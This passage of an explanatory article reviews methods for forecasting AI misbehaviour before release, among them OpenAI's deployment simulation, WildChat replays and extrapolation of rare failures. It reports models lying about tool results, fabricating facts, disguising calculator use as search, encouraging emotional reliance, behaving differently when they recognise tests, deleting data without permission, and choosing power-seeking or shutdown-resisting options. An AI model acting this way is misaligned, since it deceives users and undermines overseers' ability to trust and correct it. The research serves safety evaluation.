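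RoboWorld's 0.989 has a much narrower interval, from 0.94 to 0.998, but the interval for its 0.901 with plain success rates runs from 0.54 to 0.98. Trying several scoring rules on the same eight policies and reporting the best match also tends to overstate the correlation, as when a trading firm reports its best backtest. DeepMind's 0.86 for altered scenes is even weaker evidence because it covers only four kinds of change. Its interval runs from −0.58 to almost 1, and would still include zero if the unaltered scenes counted as a fifth condition.

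Generating more videos makes each policy's score more precise, but it doesn't increase the number of policies tested. The calculation also assumes that the next policy will resemble those already tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. This is a serious problem for testing before release, because the candidate is always a new policy.

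Some high correlations also come from easier tests. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, but its world model replayed movements that the policies had made on real robots. The policies never reacted to generated images, so errors in the video couldn't affect their actions.

Jeon and colleagues also edited their starting images to show places such as spacecraft and mine tunnels, and the resulting scores still correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. They take this to suggest that the simulator could test robots for such places. But nobody ran the policies in a real spacecraft or mine, and a simulator unaffected by the surroundings would have done just as well on this comparison.

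A developer who needs a success rate for one new policy still has to run some real trials, but a simulator can reduce the number. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) corrects simulated scores with a smaller set of paired real ones, much as Sim2Val does for cars, and calculates a confidence interval for the real score. In a test where the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.59, the method needed just over 20 percent fewer real trials than testing on the robot alone.

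## Chat models: replaying past conversations through the next model

A company can test a new chat model by taking a recorded conversation, having the model write the next reply, and judging that reply. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*. It works because the reply itself is often the failure. If a model tells a user that it searched the web when it didn't, a tester can see this without knowing what the user did next. To judge a robot arm's movement, by contrast, testers have to simulate its effect on the objects on the table. In June 2026 Williams and colleagues published the method's forecasts for three releases alongside the rates that OpenAI later measured, and some of the forecasts were badly wrong.

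Users can ask a chatbot for anything, so it can fail in many more ways than a sepsis alarm. Most of these failures are rare. For GPT-5.4, one of the models in the study, the most common kind of misbehaviour appeared in about 3 in 1,000 replies and the rarest in about 2 in 100,000.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to plan a holiday and then asked it to check the train times. If OpenAI's program samples the second message, it deletes GPT-5.2's answer to that message and everything after it. The candidate, GPT-5.4, then writes its own answer based on the remaining conversation, and can use tools such as web search. OpenAI repeats this for a random sample of conversations, so common requests appear more often than unusual ones, as in real use.

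Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't already tracking. Staff add any that matter to the list and freeze the grader's instructions. The forecast is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags. After release, the same grader grades a sample of the new model's real replies. OpenAI can then check whether its list missed anything, whether each kind of misbehaviour rose or fell as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones.

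Unlike an estimate from logged treatments, this forecast needs no importance weights, because the candidate actually writes the reply that the grader scores.

The simulation stops after one reply because the user's later messages were responses to the old model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. Still, the candidate always replies in a conversation that its predecessor has shaped, so if it tends to talk users into something over thirty messages, it will write only one of them in the simulation.

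OpenAI uses the same grader before and after release. If the grader misses half of all lies, it will miss about half in both the simulation and real use, so the forecast can still look perfect. The comparison therefore shows how well OpenAI can predict the grader's labels. Williams and colleagues had validated the graders for earlier releases, but they acknowledge that the labels may be imperfect.

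### The data and the competing forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models. It left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses.

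The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or treatment of users, such as hate, help with violent crime, or encouraging someone to depend emotionally on the chatbot. The other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The other used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These exist for nine of the harmful-content categories. A model's failure rate on difficult prompts is much higher than in ordinary use, so the researchers had to convert it. For each category they fitted:

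log(rate in real use) = α × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β

Only three earlier models were available to estimate α and β. For extremism, none of the three had failed on a single difficult prompt, so there was almost no data to fit. The difficult prompts were therefore a fairly weak baseline for predicting exact rates, although OpenAI does use them when deciding whether to launch a model.

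### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. In the nine categories that both methods covered, rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

This result is less decisive than it looks. The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods disagreed, but three of these concerned extremism. None of the models failed on the difficult extremism prompts, so the difficult-prompt method predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult-prompt method in seven. The simulation's extremism forecasts were also based on very few replies. A rate of 1.3 in 100,000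 is only two or three replies in a sample of 200,000.

The smaller changes are harder to predict and matter less. Of the 14, the simulation predicted eight correctly and the difficult prompts nine, about as many as guessing would. Some of these changes were probably noise, such as a move from 11.3 to 11.4 in 100,000.

### Forecasting the rates themselves

Over all 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5, where 1 would be perfect, and a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Assuming no change from the previous model works about as well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the rates that Williams and colleagues published is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the GPT-5.2 rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both. The simulation was wrong by more than a factor of two in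 five categories and the old rates in seven, but the simulation's worst error was a factor of 21, compared with 5 for the old rates.

The researchers *preregistered* a formal test, which means they publicly filed their forecasts, scoring rule and statistical methods in advance so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. They filed the first version on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they filed new forecasts, a day before they first looked at the real outcomes. OpenAI therefore made the April forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but after the model's release.

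The researchers then found two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. They had calculated the difficult-prompts forecasts wrongly, and they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 in 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows how the results changed. To get each p-value, the researchers tried every combination of plus and minus signs on the categories' differences in log-likelihood score. The p-value is the share of combinations that favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did, so a small p-value is evidence that the simulation was better.

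| Version of the forecasts | p-value against no change | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

No version of the simulation convincingly beat the assumption that nothing would change. The final version beat the difficult prompts with a p-value of 0.047 (24 of 512 combinations), just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts that OpenAI finalized before release did not clearly beat either alternative.

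A p-value of 0.66 doesn't show that the simulation is worse than assuming no change. Log-likelihood gives most weight to common failures, so a few categories largely decided the result. If the simulation had tied with the no-change assumption on fabricated facts, its average score would have been better.

Williams and colleagues also point out that the simulation had smaller errors than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those are the categories OpenAI most needs to forecast. But selecting them this way favors the simulation, because assuming no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one. The simulation had smaller errors in only three of the nine categories that changed less, and nobody knows before release which group a category will fall into.

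### Three forecasts for GPT-5.4

Three of the dishonesty categories show how accurate and how inaccurate the forecasts could be. *Lying about tools* means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. *Fabricated facts* means presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates it isn't. *Calculator hacking* means using the web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if the model had used it to search. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

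| | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple to about 1 in 500 replies. Someone who relied on GPT-5.2's record would have missed this increase. The simulation also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but it rose by a fifth.

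The calculator hacking forecast was the worst of the 20. OpenAI would have expected the problem to shrink by about 85 percent, but it more than tripled. The forecast rate was 17 cases per million replies, and the observed rate was 352 per million. This kind of lie does little harm to most users, but an equally large error in a forecast of dangerous medical advice would be serious.

The forecast for replies that encouraged emotional reliance was a less dramatic miss, but it may be more important. These replies occurred 12.6 times in 100,000 with GPT-5.2. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6, but the observed rate was 32.1. Emotional reliance was one of the problems that OpenAI's launch tests did not yet cover when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025.

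### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the test environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed its own conversations through it. They could then split the forecast's error into two parts:

forecast / observed rate = (forecast / rate in replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (rate in that replay / observed rate)

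The first ratio compares the same model in the same test environment on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. The second compares a replay with real use of the same model on the same kinds of conversation, so it measures the effect of the test environment. The two effects can partly cancel if one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The environment must therefore have made calculator hacking look at least eight times rarer than it was. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT users, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking was probably very sensitive to such differences because it depends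 on how the model uses its browser.

They consider this good news because engineers can improve a test environment but can't control what users will ask. That view is reasonable for small steps between similar models, which is all the study covered. But a model that can do something new may attract requests that old conversations don't include.

The rate for the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although the reverse was true for the most variable categories. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The latest GPT-5.2 conversations in the study dated from January 31, nearly six weeks before OpenAI began measuring GPT-5.4 on March 12. More recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

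Comparing two simulations can also remove some of the environment's error. When GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations, the grader flagged harassment 37.6 times in 100,000, while the real rate was 56.0, so the simulation evidently missed about a third of the harassment. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, well below GPT-5.2's real rate but almost the same as its simulated rate. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates (36.5/37.6) gives 54.4, much closer to the observed 63.4. Across all nine categories that the difficult prompts cover, the correction helps less, reducing the average error from about 1.6 to 1.5.

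### Finding misbehaviour that nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams, Raymond and Carroll reported it in a December 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, an early version of this research. The June study then simulated GPT-5.1 using conversations from the GPT-5 period, and its automated audit found the behaviour. OpenAI could therefore have discovered it before release, even though the old model hadn't behaved that way in the original conversations. A fixed set of test questions about known problems would probably have missed it.

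The audit's single success, finding calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, was an easy one because the behaviour had the highest rate of any dishonest behaviour in the study and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit. They call the evidence limited. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new, which is consistent with their forecast but is little evidence of how well the audit finds less common problems.

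### Whether the model can tell

Models often behave differently when they recognise a test, so a simulation that looks like real use has an advantage. Williams and colleagues gave complete GPT-5.2 conversations to a separate copy of the model and had it decide whether each was a test. It classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100 percent for traditional tests, including mathematics competitions and coding benchmarks. It usually recognised the traditional tests by their format, such as a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people doing school assignments or trying out the model.

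The researchers also measured how often GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that it was in a test. This happened in 0.018 percent of real conversations, compared with 1.2 to 26.8 percent in traditional tests for misbehaviour. *Metagaming*, which here means any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, occurred in 0.12 percent of real conversations and 0.84 to 76 percent in the traditional tests. On every measure, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

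These differences are large, but GPT-5.2 had an easy task because it had written the earlier replies in the conversations it was continuing. A real candidate has to continue conversations written in another model's style, which could make it suspect a test. An average can also hide suspicion in the few risky conversations that matter most. Some of that suspicion would also occur in real use, where a tool error or an unexpectedly changed file can look like part of a test.

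### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replay is much harder when a model can act. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and it can edit files, contact other computers and delete data. Recreating the exact state of every system is often impractical, and running an untested model on the real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses, much as Nubank's simulator does for its customer-service agent. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.4 as the simulator and GPT-5.5 as the candidate.

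The simulator had four resources. It had the original record of the task, so it could give the same answer to the same command and reproduce events such as a lost connection. It had a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could actually run commands that didn't need outside systems. It could look up real responses to similar commands in other tasks. It could also read from some live services but not change them.

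To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the real and simulated versions of a task in random order and had it pick the real one. If the judge can't tell them apart, it will pick the simulated version half the time. Suppose it correctly identifies the real version in some share of pairs and guesses in the rest. If it picks the simulated version with probability w, that share is 1 − 2w.

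| Test | Simulated version picked as real | Share of pairs the judge could tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| June study, simulator without help | 11.6% | 77% |
| June study, simulator with all four kinds of help | 49.5% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | 47.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | 42% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, before release | 42.6% | 15% |

The 49.5 percent figure slightly overstates the simulator's realism, because the researchers had improved the simulator over eight rounds by testing it against this kind of judge. They had also improved the judge, which makes the result more credible. The later figures come from OpenAI's reports on individual models. For the last two, OpenAI used a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have been better at spotting fakes. Differences in how the models write may also have helped the judge, so the lower figures don't prove that the simulated tools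 got worse.

A simulation can look real and still give the wrong failure rate. A better check is to replay an old model's tasks through the same model and compare the simulated rate of misbehaviour with the real one. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI says the two rates were "just about" within the margin of error. It has not shown that simulated rates are equally accurate when a new model takes a very different path through a task. The original record is less useful in those cases, so the simulator has to generate more of the responses without it.

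### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on its safety tests, with each major model. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) was the first to include deployment simulation. It covered 11 categories of harmful content and predicted that the rate would fall in eight of them. The June study found that the rate had risen in eight of the 11, and that the card had predicted the right direction for four. The revised April forecasts, compared with the old rates in the same way, had the right direction for seven.

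This comparison is rough because OpenAI seems to have changed its measurements between the card and the June study. For example, GPT-5.2's rate of prohibited sexual content was about 60 in 100,000 in the card and 89 in the study. OpenAI also used the forecasts mainly to look for big increases, and concluded that very significant ones were unlikely. But the card predicted that emotional reliance would fall from about 16 to 10 in 100,000, and the June study found that it had risen from 13 to 32. That miss makes it hard to call the forecasts a successful warning system, even if the absolute rate stayed low.

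In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the method as experimental and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. It also suggested that removing personal details from conversations might make the grader flag fabricated facts by mistake. OpenAI never checked these forecasts properly. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said that by July the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates to be feasible.

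Such changes can have a very large effect. The April card forecast about 56 harassment violations in 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5. The July card forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, and reported no significant difference in harassment between the two. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore come from how OpenAI measured harassment. Freezing the grader for one release keeps that release's forecast and outcome comparable, but it doesn't make forecasts from different system cards comparable.

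For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared simulations of the new model and GPT-5.5, which avoids some of the bias in the earlier forecasts. It predicted 40 percent more prohibited sexual content, about 40 percent fewer bad responses on mental health, 10 percent less concealed uncertainty and about 30 percent fewer false claims of finished work. These were the only changes it called significant. However, it used a lenient test that would flag up to one unchanged category in ten, and it didn't adjust for the number of categories. If it tested about 20, one or two of the four changes could easily be due to chance.

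OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5 to check the test environment. The median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for dishonesty. Chance could explain most of the error for harmful content, but several of the dishonesty errors were too large to be chance. This check is useful because OpenAI can do it before releasing the new model, although it can't show whether users will have different conversations with that model.

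The forecasts for coding agents cover use by OpenAI's own staff. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored staff use of the model. This is encouraging for a type of failure that can do real damage, but it wasn't a pure forecast, because some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

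In September, OpenAI ran the same kind of simulation for GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for such severe actions, 53 percent fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few flags, the 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from about 30 to 69 percent, so an improvement is likely but its size is uncertain. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which is reserved for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, finding no such flags in 54,218 tasks is still consistent with a rate of up to about 1 in 18,000.

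Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6 percent of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent for the original tasks, which various models had carried out. After OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned this possibility, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags. This makes it less likely that awareness of testing explains the improvement, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

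### A public substitute

Only OpenAI can replay its users' private conversations, so outsiders cannot check its forecasts. Public conversations may be a partial substitute. WildChat contains about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024, by people who got free use of older ChatGPT models in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with each model's real rates.

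Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, where guessing would get 50 percent. This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but it would be a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

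*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat's rates and the real ones was 0.65, and 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate. A public collection can therefore reveal a fault specific to a new model, even when its conversations are years older than the model.

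Outside auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the grader needs to judge some kinds of dishonesty. Without that reasoning, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. The grader can't easily tell from an answer alone that a model was less sure than it sounded.

WildChat is much less useful for agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3 percent are only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. That figure probably exaggerates the problem because it uses raw ratios, which can become enormous when one of the rates is close to zero. The average error across the eight dishonesty categories, which include those six,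 was only 3.6, so the two figures must have been calculated differently.

WildChat also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag any behaviour as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes test conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

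The agreement might mean that behaviour in ordinary chats predicts behaviour in dangerous situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest the more cautious explanation that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults such as making things up. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

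The number of replayed conversations limits how rare a failure an auditor can find. A failure with a rate of 3 in 100,000 conversations has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replayed WildChat conversations. With its larger private samples, OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

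## Rare failures: from a thousand test queries to a hundred thousand

OpenAI's replays can measure a failure only if it occurs in them. If a company tests a chatbot on 1,000 queries and sees no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 300 in 100,000, by the rule of three. Counting failures also ignores how close each query came to producing a harmful answer, and some may have come much closer than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to forecast failures that never occurred in the test. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

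### How close a query comes to failing

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query might get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that a single answer to it will show a given behaviour. Testers can estimate it by sending the query many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, they can instead multiply the probabilities the model gives to each successive word, which takes a single run.

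Jones and colleagues forecast three risks from these probabilities. In the table, pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i, and n is the number of queries after release.

| Risk | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | largest pᵢ | how often the most dangerous query works |
| Behaviour frequency | share of queries with pᵢ above a threshold | how common the queries are that regularly cause a failure |
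| Aggregate risk | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | chance of at least one failure if each query gets one answer |

Aggregate risk can be high even when every query looks nearly harmless. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent.

### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

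ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. For example, 1 in 100,000 becomes −2.44, 1 in 1,000 becomes −1.93, and 1 in 2 becomes 0.37. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate what share of all queries would score above each one. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, S:

log S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so:

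log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

Since log(1/n) equals −log n, this gives:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The forecast for the worst of n queries is then p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The paper's formula for Q(n) has log n − b, which is a sign error.

Suppose a company tests 999 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000, the tenth highest is 1 in 100,000, and the ten scores happen to lie exactly on a line. A standard estimate puts the share of queries at or above the i-th highest of m scores at i/(m + 1), which is 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 1 in 100 for the tenth. The line through these points has a = −4.51 and b = −15.62. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so Q is −0.91 and the forecast for the worst query is 8.3 percent. (The misprinted formula would give 99.8 percent.)

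| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.001% | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.3% | forecast |

From each row to the next, −log p is multiplied by 0.6, so the relationship is a power law. The same line predicts that about 1 query in 32 million has an elicitation probability above 50 percent. If the other queries also follow the line, the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 answers is about 58 percent. For one answer to each of the 999 test queries, the chance would have been only about 0.2 percent.

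Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the largest of many independent values tends towards one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that looks nearly straight on this kind of graph. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel pattern by a loose analogy with training, in which a model's errors fall as a power of the computing used. Their method's success in their tests is a stronger argument for it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that many tails are not straight. The largest values from a normal distribution also tend towards the Gumbel pattern, but the normal distribution's own tail keeps curving, so a straight line through ten points will eventually diverge from it.

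### How accurate the forecasts were

In the first experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological substances, all meant to get dangerous instructions out of the model being tested. Jones and colleagues divided these queries at random into small test sets and much larger sets that stood in for real use. They compared their method with a log-normal fit, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so ordinary queries mostly determine its shape.

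Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86 percent of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But in the detailed results for the worst query, which cover four models, test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and 10,000 to 90,000 later queries, only 72 percent of the forecasts were that close. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal fit. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the i/(m + 1) estimate tends to raise these forecasts, because on a logarithmic scale the top test scores are usually rarer than the estimate implies.

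The table converts the average errors on a logarithmic scale into multiplicative errors.

| Forecast | Error of the line | Error of the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous information | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| At least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 19 | 330 |
| Share of system prompts that cause a misaligned action | 11 | 12,500 |

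Although 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was a factor of 47, so the remaining 28 percent must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of these misses involved tiny probabilities, because the experiment measured how likely the model was to produce one exact sentence. The average difference between the forecast and actual probabilities was less than 2 percentage points.

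A smaller experiment was more realistic. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer containing a key term for the substance. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50 percent but a later one did, the method predicted this 75 percent of the time. That figure leaves out false alarms, so it doesn't show how far a developer could trust a warning. The experiment also took at least a million answers, which is a lot for a method meant to avoid large tests.

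The researchers then looked at power-seeking, resisting shutdown and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. They treated each of 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a legal or medical assistant, as a query. With each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions offering one misaligned action and one acceptable one. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit.

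Many of these forecasts were easy because a prompt in the test had already made the misaligned choice the more likely one. When no test prompt had done so, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was much smaller. The two methods were about equally accurate on scores that combined ten questions. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

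They also tried using the forecasts to plan red-teaming. A tester with a fixed budget could use Claude 3.5 Haiku to write many attacks or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed cost 10 to 100 times as much per query, to write fewer. The forecasts correctly predicted which model would find the more dangerous query in 63 percent of 223 settings, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the model that won more often. Their accuracy rose to 79 percent when the two models' best attacks differed by a factor of more than 100. A tester could save some effort this way, but the overall improvement is modest.

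None of these experiments made forecasts beyond about a thousand times the size of the test. Popular chatbots receive billions of queries, and Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching that scale takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, which on such a graph is twice as far as their longest forecasts. In the red-teaming experiment, the forecasts tended to be too high, and by more at larger scales.

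### When the test misses the worst kind of query

The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones are independent draws from the same source. Jones and colleagues ensured this by randomly splitting a single pool of queries. A company can approximate it with recent conversations or a small trial, but attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it.

A small test can miss a rare kind of query even if the assumption holds. Suppose that in the example above, 1 query in 50,000 uses a trick that works half the time. The test of 999 queries has a 98 percent chance of containing no such query, in which case the forecast for the worst of 100,000 would still be 8.3 percent. But those 100,000 queries have an 86 percent chance of containing at least one, which would make the worst-query risk at least 50 percent.

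Checking that the test resembles real use overall doesn't solve this problem, because adding one unusual query in every 50,000 barely changes the average query. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, with enough queries, two sources can be nearly identical by two standard measures of difference and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their most extreme scores.

They also found the problem in real conversations. They took messages marked as toxic in WildChat, the public collection that Sheahan and Carroll used for replay, and forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 messages to forecast the result for another 2,050 from the same pool, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

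Jones and colleagues' forecasts had mostly been too high, but a developer can't treat that tendency as a safety margin. A likely reason for the difference is that a single model wrote all their queries about dangerous substances from one set of instructions. Messages from real people are probably more varied and more likely to include a rare, unusually dangerous kind.

Forecast errors grow when the test queries and later queries come from different sources. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a small model to keep a password secret and tested it with attempts to extract the password. When the test contained only the mildest family of attacks and later use contained the others, the forecast's squared error on a logarithmic scale rose from 3.1 to 13.8, so the typical error on that scale about doubled.

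Their remedy is to train the model until its most dangerous queries fall close to the line. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment. On the toxic messages, a version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of about 3. However, the training requires a large set of queries that includes the rare kinds, and they tested it only on new queries of the same kinds. A company that has never seen a certain trick can't use this training to make the trick's effects predictable.

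### Searching for the failure and correcting for the search

Testers can also search for rare failures, then use importance weights to estimate how often they would occur without the search. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the problem *low-probability estimation*. They estimated how often small models would output a particular token (a word or piece of a word) in response to random strings of text, such as fragments of Python code. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the token. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text.

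They tried importance sampling and *activation extrapolation*. Importance sampling favours inputs that push the model towards the target token, then weights the results to correct for that bias. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal numbers for ordinary inputs and estimates how often those numbers could combine to produce the token, so it works even if none of the sampled inputs produces it. One version splits each of 65,536 recorded states into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial states. This is valid only if the two parts vary independently.

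Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But it gives an estimate of zero if the search finds nothing. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. A search would fail, but the probability of any output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

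Wu and Hilton's scoring rule couldn't handle estimates of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a rule that accepts zeros and lets the user decide how heavily to penalize underestimates. It also proposes a new method that moves towards the rare event in stages and multiplies their probabilities. For example, eight stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each give 1 in 100 million. The new method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The older pairing method could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate.

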